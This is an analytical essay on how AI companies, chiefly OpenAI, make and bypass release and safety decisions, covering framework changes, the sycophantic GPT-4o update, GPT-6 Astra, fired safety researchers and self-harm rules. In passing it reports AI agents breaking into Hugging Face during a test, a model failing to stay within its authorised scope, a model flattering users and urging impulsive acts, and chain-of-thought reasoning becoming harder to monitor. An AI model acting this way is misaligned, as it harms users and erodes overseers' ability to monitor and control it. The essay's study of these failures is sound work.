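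Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its policy, which was in force when the study appeared. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's new powers might raise its governance score, and the loss of the promise to pause might lower its score for reducing risks. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework after the study and is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

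### Who can change the rules

A developer can make a release easier by changing its framework beforehand. Anthropic's log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from roughly the last three months of that period. Many of the changes are sensible. The first version called for new evaluations every three months, and Anthropic once finished them three days late because its staff wanted to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also dropped a required safety margin that its tests could not measure with confidence.

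Other changes reduce what the company has to guard against. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may be. But an employee could plausibly plan a theft at a company with such valuable models, and because the requirement was removed, nobody had to approve a release that broke it.

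At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and several other senior people can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. OpenAI presents important changes to the board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish company "for oversight", and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore release a model under changed rules before outsiders learn of the change. Publishing changes before the next release would easily fix this.

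OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had already made close monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing bill.

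In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. OpenAI's eventual goal is a safety case, a full, evidence-backed argument like those nuclear operators have to make. This would move an important decision to long before release, when the model may already be able to do damage but product managers have not yet promised it to anyone. It would also create a new role for a reviewer who can refuse to let the training continue.

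### Ordinary product changes

Most safety frameworks do not apply to everyday decisions about what a model may say. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework deals with severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The 47 yearly deaths from the relaxed filter would happen one at a time, so even ten times as many would probably fall outside the framework.

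Similarly, the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to documents such as the company's Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. OpenAI (2025) explained before an AI summit in Paris that its platform safety teams write the usage rules, monitor how models behave and act against users who break the rules. These teams also pass what they learn to the researchers who make the models safer.

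Writing rules for users is a different job from deciding what the model will answer. In the drug-dose example, the head of product let an assistant answer questions that it had previously refused. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not identify who at the company makes such a decision. OpenAI runs lighter tests from time to time, for instance when it releases an updated model. But under the framework, those tests are meant to detect signs of catastrophic risk, so they would be unlikely to catch an answer that gives an adult's dose for a child.

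There are good reasons not to send these changes to the Safety Advisory Group. A large developer may adjust its models many times a week, and senior people who had to approve every change would soon sign without reading. Delegating the decision to a product manager is reasonable if she knows the decision is hers and has seen the test results. The developer could publish which job carries that authority and how much expected harm would require her to refer a change to someone more senior.

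## Release decisions on record and the objections raised to them

In 2021, two years before Anthropic published the first safety framework, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. They agreed on levels of capability at which a model needed a review before its first release or its use in other products. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that also sells its models, has written that the board reviewed several of them, including GPT-4. Former OpenAI insiders describe a less orderly process.

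### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India on users of its Bing search engine, who did not know which model they were talking to. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance.

It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. According to Madhyamam, nobody told the company's leadership at the time. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Altman may not have known either if "leadership" includes him, but if it means only the directors, he left out something they needed to know. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

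Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. In 2023 Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", which may be true of 2020 but leaves out the later use of GPT-4. Since Microsoft had good reason not to admit the test, its admission is good evidence that the test happened. The evidence that OpenAI objected is weaker, because it comes from what people told a magazine.

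If OpenAI did object, it could not stop the test, because Microsoft could run the model itself. The safety board was supposed to approve releases, but for this test it could at most advise. A joint board can control releases only if each company also forbids its engineers to switch on a model without the board's approval.

### What Altman told Murati

Another dispute about safety review became public in court. In 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, sued OpenAI, Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's non-profit mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a video deposition for the trial in the spring of 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises her testimony from a report in The Verge. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model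 to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

Murati was under oath, so this is better evidence than the magazine's sources on India. She knew at first hand what Altman had told her, but that does not settle whether the lawyers had really said it. Altman might have lied, or misunderstood a lawyer who said that a full review was probably unnecessary. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and she had other complaints about Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports her saying that he undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

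Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati and other former insiders to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control on to his children. That may be true, but it doesn't address what Murati said about the safety board. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). It was ruling on his claims about the non-profit, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes her account.

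If Murati is right, a chief executive got a model past one check by saying that it had already cleared another. The company could easily prevent this trick by requiring the lawyer who grants any exemption from review to confirm it to the reviewers in writing.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. He returned within days. A later investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", though the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. The board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not uphold that decision when nearly all the staff opposed it.

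### GPT-4o and the fallback plan

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after hurried testing. An OpenAI representative, whose account appeared in the Sun Journal, said he had raised the tight schedule with Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that its preparedness team had already tested.

The team then did dry runs for a few weeks so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It had human evaluators on standby in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it warned the newly created Safety Advisory Group that a scorecard of risks was coming. The representative said the preparedness team had the full support of top executives. This whole account comes from the company's representative, who has an interest in defending the launch.

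A fallback plan of this kind makes it easier to deliver bad news, because an evaluator who finds a serious fault is only asking the company to show a slightly older model at its event, not to cancel it. But the plan only helps with faults that the evaluators can find in the time they have. If ten of 100 new models have a serious fault and one week of testing catches five of them, then five of the 95 models that pass are faulty, or about one in 19. If four weeks of testing catches nine, only one of the 91 that pass is faulty. The evaluators would report "nothing alarming" in both cases, but the report would be stronger evidence that a model has no serious fault after four weeks of testing than after one.

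The plan also made release the default. GPT-4o would be released unless someone found a problem, so rushed testing, which is less likely to find one, favored release. If the plan had instead required the full set of tests to be complete, rushed testing that left some unfinished would have delayed the release.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI has described in unusual detail a release decision that it regrets. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about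 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback, which sounds like a mistake in training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account that OpenAI published on 2 May, disclosed that the company had also considered withholding the update and decided to launch it. It had considered withholding the update because some of its own testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

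OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also had candidate changes that made better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change looked good when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

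Several kinds of evidence were available before the launch, and they did not have equal power to stop it.

| Evidence | What it indicated | Its role at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | A stand-in for how useful the model would be |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | OpenAI reported no failure | Could block a launch |
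| Tests for made-up facts and deception | OpenAI did not report the results | Mostly to track progress |
| Trial with a small number of users | People seemed to like the model | The reason OpenAI gave for launching |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some felt that something was off | Considered, then outweighed |
| Tests for sycophancy | None existed in the launch process | None |

The tests that could have blocked the GPT-4o update covered malicious requests, such as one for a poison recipe. None was well suited to catching a model that encouraged a lonely user to quit his medication, although OpenAI did also check answers about suicide and health. The gap is odd because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance,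 but their work was not part of the launch process.

The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please users will score well on those ratings even if its answers are worse in other ways. Neither the training ratings nor the trial could reveal that problem, so only the expert testers could have noticed it.

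It isn't obvious that OpenAI should have listened to the testers. They never used the word sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't published how often its testers object. If they had called all five slightly off and the other four did no harm, overruling them was an understandable mistake. If they had complained only about this one, they had been right every time and OpenAI ignored that. The strongest argument against the launch is that OpenAI would have lost little by waiting, since the old version was working and another week could have gone into finding out what the testers had noticed.

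OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", a franker admission than most companies make. But it writes "we" throughout, lists the author as OpenAI and doesn't give the decision-maker's job title, so readers can't tell whether a product manager, a head of research or Altman made the decision. They also can't tell whether that person spoke to the testers or only read one line about them in a summary.

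Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is an impression and the user trials look good. It had not announced this update, so it also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. A tester at the next launch can cite these promises, but she still doesn't know how many colleagues have to share her doubts or who weighs those doubts.

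### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. It began giving selected customers access two days after announcing the rating in *Path to Astra*. Because of the rating, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full abilities. These facts come from OpenAI, which attributed the decision to the company and not to any executive.

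The best-documented worry about Astra inside OpenAI was that its reasoning would be harder to monitor. Current models write out much of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the developer can read it to check what a model is doing. On the day OpenAI announced Astra's rating, the news site The Information claimed that the model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but he also said he was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, so the company knew about the decline. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked to delay Astra because of it.

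Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests. This problem is harder to fix with filters than Astra's hacking skills, because a filter can refuse a user who asks for help with an attack but does less about a model that oversteps during an innocent task. If OpenAI later trains the model to stay within bounds in 99% of tests, someone will still have to decide whether that is reliable enough for release.

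### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI denies having disbanded its preparedness team, which had rehearsed the GPT-4o tests. The Financial Times, which reported that the team was disbanded at the end of July 2026, has not withdrawn its report. Many journalists repeated it, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Constantin later admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her version.

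The two sides may disagree about little more than the word "disbanded". According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had come from Anthropic in February and would now concentrate on AI that improves itself. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but OpenAI's denial did not name a new head of preparedness. The team's leader has moved to one part of the subject and its other work belongs to people in other teams, so it could fairly be described as disbanded or not.

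Critics see the change as part of a longer series. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment groups, all concerned with long-term risk. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam had all recently left. But the chief operating officer had also left and the chief revenue officer was leaving, so some of this turnover probably has nothing to do with safety.

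The reorganisation came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which looks bad. It could mean that executives wanted fewer people in a position to object before a share sale, or that the attack had convinced them the old arrangement wasn't working. No public evidence shows that the team was punished for opposing a particular release. The lack of a single overview would matter most in another hurried launch. In 2024 one team could notice that the schedule was too tight and raise it with the chief technology officer, but it is less clear whose job that is now.

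### Three dismissed researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI began looking for a leak after The Information published a story about Astra. Its security staff asked the three and others to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

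OpenAI's investigators suspected that secrets about the design of its models had reached Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has since hired him. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation.

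| | The reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, as OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked to lose it, and reported a sensitive email she opened by mistake |

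The accounts of what Korbak and Balesni heard come partly from their own posts, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprinted. Korbak wrote that he believed the real reason for his firing was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the attack, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. Balesni had been promoting an agreement among companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

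On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that OpenAI had developed its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and that conduct which had been normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal. They asked the company to keep its promise to let in outside assessors, stop making its models harder to monitor, set out clearly how employees may work with safety organisations, and share the letter widely among staff.

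OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry.

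OpenAI's concern about secrets has some basis. A rival that learned how Astra works could save months of research. Even Anthropic, which has agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its employees', withholds its models' architecture because of the risk of leaks. A company also can't let each researcher decide alone what is safe to pass on. But OpenAI hasn't said which policy the three broke or what the further breach was. It says it keeps employment matters private, but that privacy normally protects the employee, and these employees could agree to waive it.

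It would help to know how OpenAI treated people who did the same things without criticising it. The company says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. If some of them also used Signal and kept their jobs, the policy explanation looks weak. If OpenAI has fired uncritical staff for similar breaches, Korbak's suspicion is much weaker. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for those files without publishing any trade secrets. This would be a good use of the committee, because its members can also stop a release and need researchers willing to tell them when they should.

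None of the three had publicly tried to block a particular launch, so their dismissal isn't a clear case of a company punishing someone for opposing a release. It may still affect other employees in much the same way. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but such fear would be unsurprising. An engineer who thinks the next model needs another month of tests cannot tell from OpenAI's statement whether she could be fired for checking her reasoning with someone at METR.

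The law would probably not protect her. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who explains that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not those who go to a private organisation or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect that second group, and he withheld his opinion on these dismissals until more facts came out. Representative Greg Casar called the firings outrageous and said it looked as if OpenAI was getting rid of whistleblowers.

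Wang wrote that the three were not the first to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on its Superalignment team, over alleged leaks. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, the month of the GPT-4o launch, and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, though OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, also resigned, and gave up his shares so that he could criticise OpenAI in future, Transformer reported. Few employees can afford to do the same, so others may have left with similar worries and kept quiet.

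### Decisions that leave no trace

People write about release decisions when something goes wrong. If a review board handles 50 models and executives bypass it twice, its compliance rate is 96%, but outsiders will hear only about the two bypasses. Microsoft says the Deployment Safety Board reviewed several models, but nobody had a reason to leak, sue or testify over the reviews that went smoothly.

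Bad approvals can go unnoticed. OpenAI's April 2025 update became public knowledge because millions of people could see the model's flattery. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at spotting users in distress, the testers would have had the same vague feeling that something was off, the trial results would have looked just as good, and OpenAI might never have written about it.

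Most of these cases are about OpenAI, but that doesn't mean it makes worse decisions than its rivals. It has more users than most of them, a co-founder sued it, and many of its former employees talk to journalists. It also published the most revealing document, its own account of the GPT-4o update, and a company that admitted nothing would look better by comparison.

The record also contains few abandoned launches. The delays that outsiders hear about are often ones the company wants known, such as Anthropic's delay to Mythos, and outsiders can't compare them with the launches that the same people approved over someone's objection.

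## Relaxed restrictions and accepted harms on record

Companies rarely announce that they have relaxed a restriction or decided to tolerate a known failure, but some of these decisions have become public through lawsuits, leaks and the companies' own statements.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these groups contain roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

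These estimates are uncertain because a detector for something rare raises many false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users actually show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 0.15% of users, three times the true share. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned that its numbers might change materially.

The figures also include people in distress whether or not ChatGPT made them worse, and it probably helped some of them. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how often ChatGPT answered badly and what happened to the user afterwards. OpenAI said that recent changes had cut the rate of inadequate answers about suicide and self-harm by about 65%, but did not publish the rate itself. If each of the 1.2 million users had one such conversation a week, a drop from 10% to 3.5% would still leave 42,000 of them with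 an inadequate answer each week, while a drop from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200.

Whether an answer is inadequate is partly a matter of opinion. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work, and those who rated the model's answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models, but it did not say how many inadequate answers it would tolerate or who would decide. Its launch process had no such tests when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update that April.

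### The plan for adult content

Thirteen days before OpenAI published these estimates, Altman sounded much more confident. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quoted a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax its restrictions "in most cases". It would also allow erotica for age-verified adults from around December. He argued that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to the many people without mental health problems. That is a fair point, and a 65% cut in inadequate answers gives some support to his claim about mitigation. But about a third of those answers remained, and he did not explain in his post why that was few enough.

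Earlier the same day, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' well-being. The company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council had no veto. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Altman had not warned his staff about the erotica plan.

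OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. All eight members objected, though OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and minors to gain access. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

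Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products, also opposed the plan, which the chief executive had already promised to the public. OpenAI fired her in early 2026. Futurism reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot check the company's reason for firing her, as with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October.

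Objectors could point to the error rate of the software OpenAI planned to use to estimate users' ages, which at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so about 12 million of them would have been classified as adults. If one in 20 of those had tried adult mode, it would have reached 600,000 minors a week. OpenAI could make the software stricter, but it would then mistake more adults for teenagers, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that adults were already complaining about this.

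When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

The December launch had slipped after Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to focus on the core of ChatGPT (Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*). In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely and wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment first. In September the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's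 *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Altman clearly approved this plan, but it is harder to say who stopped it. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The timing fits, since work continued for weeks after the council objected unanimously in January. But the technical problems and the lawsuits over users' deaths were also reasons to stop, and OpenAI has not said whose argument persuaded it. If the investors persuaded it, the council had little influence even though its advice was right.

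### Changes to the rules on self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later, alleges that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on self-harm before Adam died.

| Date | The rule, as the complaint quotes it | How the parents read it |
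|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, point them to help, and do not change or quit the conversation; do not encourage or enable self-harm | Keep the user talking, whatever the risk |
| February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content, but under "take extra care in risky situations"; the ban on encouraging or enabling it remains | Discussion of self-harm is now permitted |

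The 2022 rule seems narrower than the parents claim. A boy who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for content that promotes suicide, so the rule did not obviously require ChatGPT to turn him away. The 2024 rule may therefore have covered a situation that the earlier one left open. A flat refusal can also leave someone alone when they most need help, so a careful person could have approved the change without considering engagement.

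The parents allege that OpenAI made the change to keep users talking. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that it was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". According to the complaint, the new rule appeared five days before the launch of GPT-4o. That timing is suggestive but doesn't establish a motive. Emails between the people who wrote the rule would be much better evidence.

Edelson also calls the instructions contradictory, because the model had to continue the conversation without encouraging self-harm. Crisis-line counsellors routinely do both, so the more important question is whether ChatGPT could do so reliably, particularly after hundreds of messages. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards sometimes weaken in long conversations. It said it had learned this "over time", but did not say when.

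The complaint suggests that OpenAI could have found out earlier. In tests that asked a single harmful question, GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns, the score fell to 73.5%. The longer tests may have been harder than ordinary use, so we can't conclude that ChatGPT failed a quarter of such users. But people have long conversations with chatbots, and whoever accepted the perfect score as sufficient was relying on tests of single questions.

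It is difficult to connect either rule change to Adam's death. His parents say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, after the February revision. But they also say ChatGPT was already discussing methods of suicide with him in January. The 2024 change cannot be tested by comparing his chats before and after it, because he only began using ChatGPT regularly that September, when the new rule was already in force.

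In November 2025 OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help and had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It said he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used the chatbot. The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him more than 200 times. Both counts could be right, in which case ChatGPT followed its rule only part of the time.

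OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Its terms forbade asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). Defendants commonly list every defence they have, so this may not be what OpenAI's executives believe. It is a weak moral argument, because a company that writes detailed instructions for talking to suicidal users has foreseen that they will use its product. Edelson said OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else" (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*).

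OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that Adam's parents quoted his chats selectively, but it does not discuss the rule changes. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court. That is reasonable advice about what caused Adam's death, but OpenAI could still explain who rewrote the self-harm rules and why, without revealing anything about him.

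The parents hold Altman personally responsible, along with up to ten employees listed in the complaint as "John Doe" because the lawyers do not know their names. The parents allege that these employees cut testing short, overrode calls for delay or put engagement ahead of suicide prevention. If these employees exist, the bereaved family has had to sue to learn their names.

OpenAI has not returned to the 2022 wording. For its October 2025 changes, it trained ChatGPT to notice distress, calm the conversation and direct the user to professional care. OpenAI therefore kept the idea that the model should stay in the conversation, and tried to make the model better at doing so.

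### Meta's standards and Grok's image editing

In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for what its chatbots could say, a document of more than 200 pages that allowed them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

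It is odd for a rule to be inconsistent with policy when three departments and the chief ethicist approved it. Perhaps they read the examples about children and accepted them, or perhaps each department checked the parts that concerned it and assumed another had checked the rest. In the second case, the people involved would be less at fault and the procedure more so. Meta could settle the question by disclosing who was responsible for the section on children.

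Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, may have had a part in the wider policy. In January 2026 Reuters reported that internal documents the state of New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit indicated he had approved giving minors access to chatbot companions despite warnings from safety staff. Meta accused the state of picking documents that suited its case.

At the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Most of the victims were women who had not consented, and some appeared to be minors. Anyone on X could make the request by publicly tagging Grok. Thubron notes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that xAI had marketed Grok with a "Spicy" mode and looser restrictions than its competitors.

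Nobody has published a document in which xAI permits this, and there may not be one, because a company can allow something by never forbidding it. CNN reported that Musk had told staff he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image tool. If that is true, he is partly responsible for the result, even if he never considered this particular use. Musk said publicly that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences. Those users deserve blame, but they could not have made the images with Grok if it had blocked their requests.

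X first limited Grok's image generation to paying customers, so fewer people could edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, but those who still could were paying for it. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer make such edits. By then some countries had blocked Grok and several regulators were investigating.

Meta and xAI both reversed themselves only after outsiders had found the problem. We know more about the approval at Meta because a leaked document identified the departments involved. Senators and journalists therefore knew which questions to ask Meta, while at xAI they could only ask Musk.

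### A banned account and the police

Sometimes a developer discovers that one of its users may be a danger to others. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person in British Columbia who had described violent scenarios to ChatGPT. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school.

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the account when it was banned. Some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI said the account's conversations had not shown a credible and imminent plan, which was its standard for contacting the authorities. It gave its information to the police after the shooting.

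That standard was defensible. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of the users are planning an attack. If it reported all of them, 1,999 of every 2,000 reports would be about harmless people, perhaps a novelist or an angry teenager, and the police might stop reading them. But the employees were worried about one account they had looked at, and were not proposing to report every banned user. If they would have picked out 50 accounts a year and two of those belonged to real attackers, one report in 25 would have been justified, and many people would accept that rate of false alarms for a chance to prevent a massacre.

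We don't know whether the police would have stopped the attack. The ban protected OpenAI's service but left everyone else as exposed as before. The people in Tumbler Ridge had no part in the discussion, and the only people arguing for them were employees whose superiors could overrule them.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts and would now report a similar one. In April, Altman apologised to the town. He answered for the decision not to report the account, but it is not publicly known whether he made it.

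### Who decides what an army may do with a model

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about whether to relax restrictions. Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the department on condition that it would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

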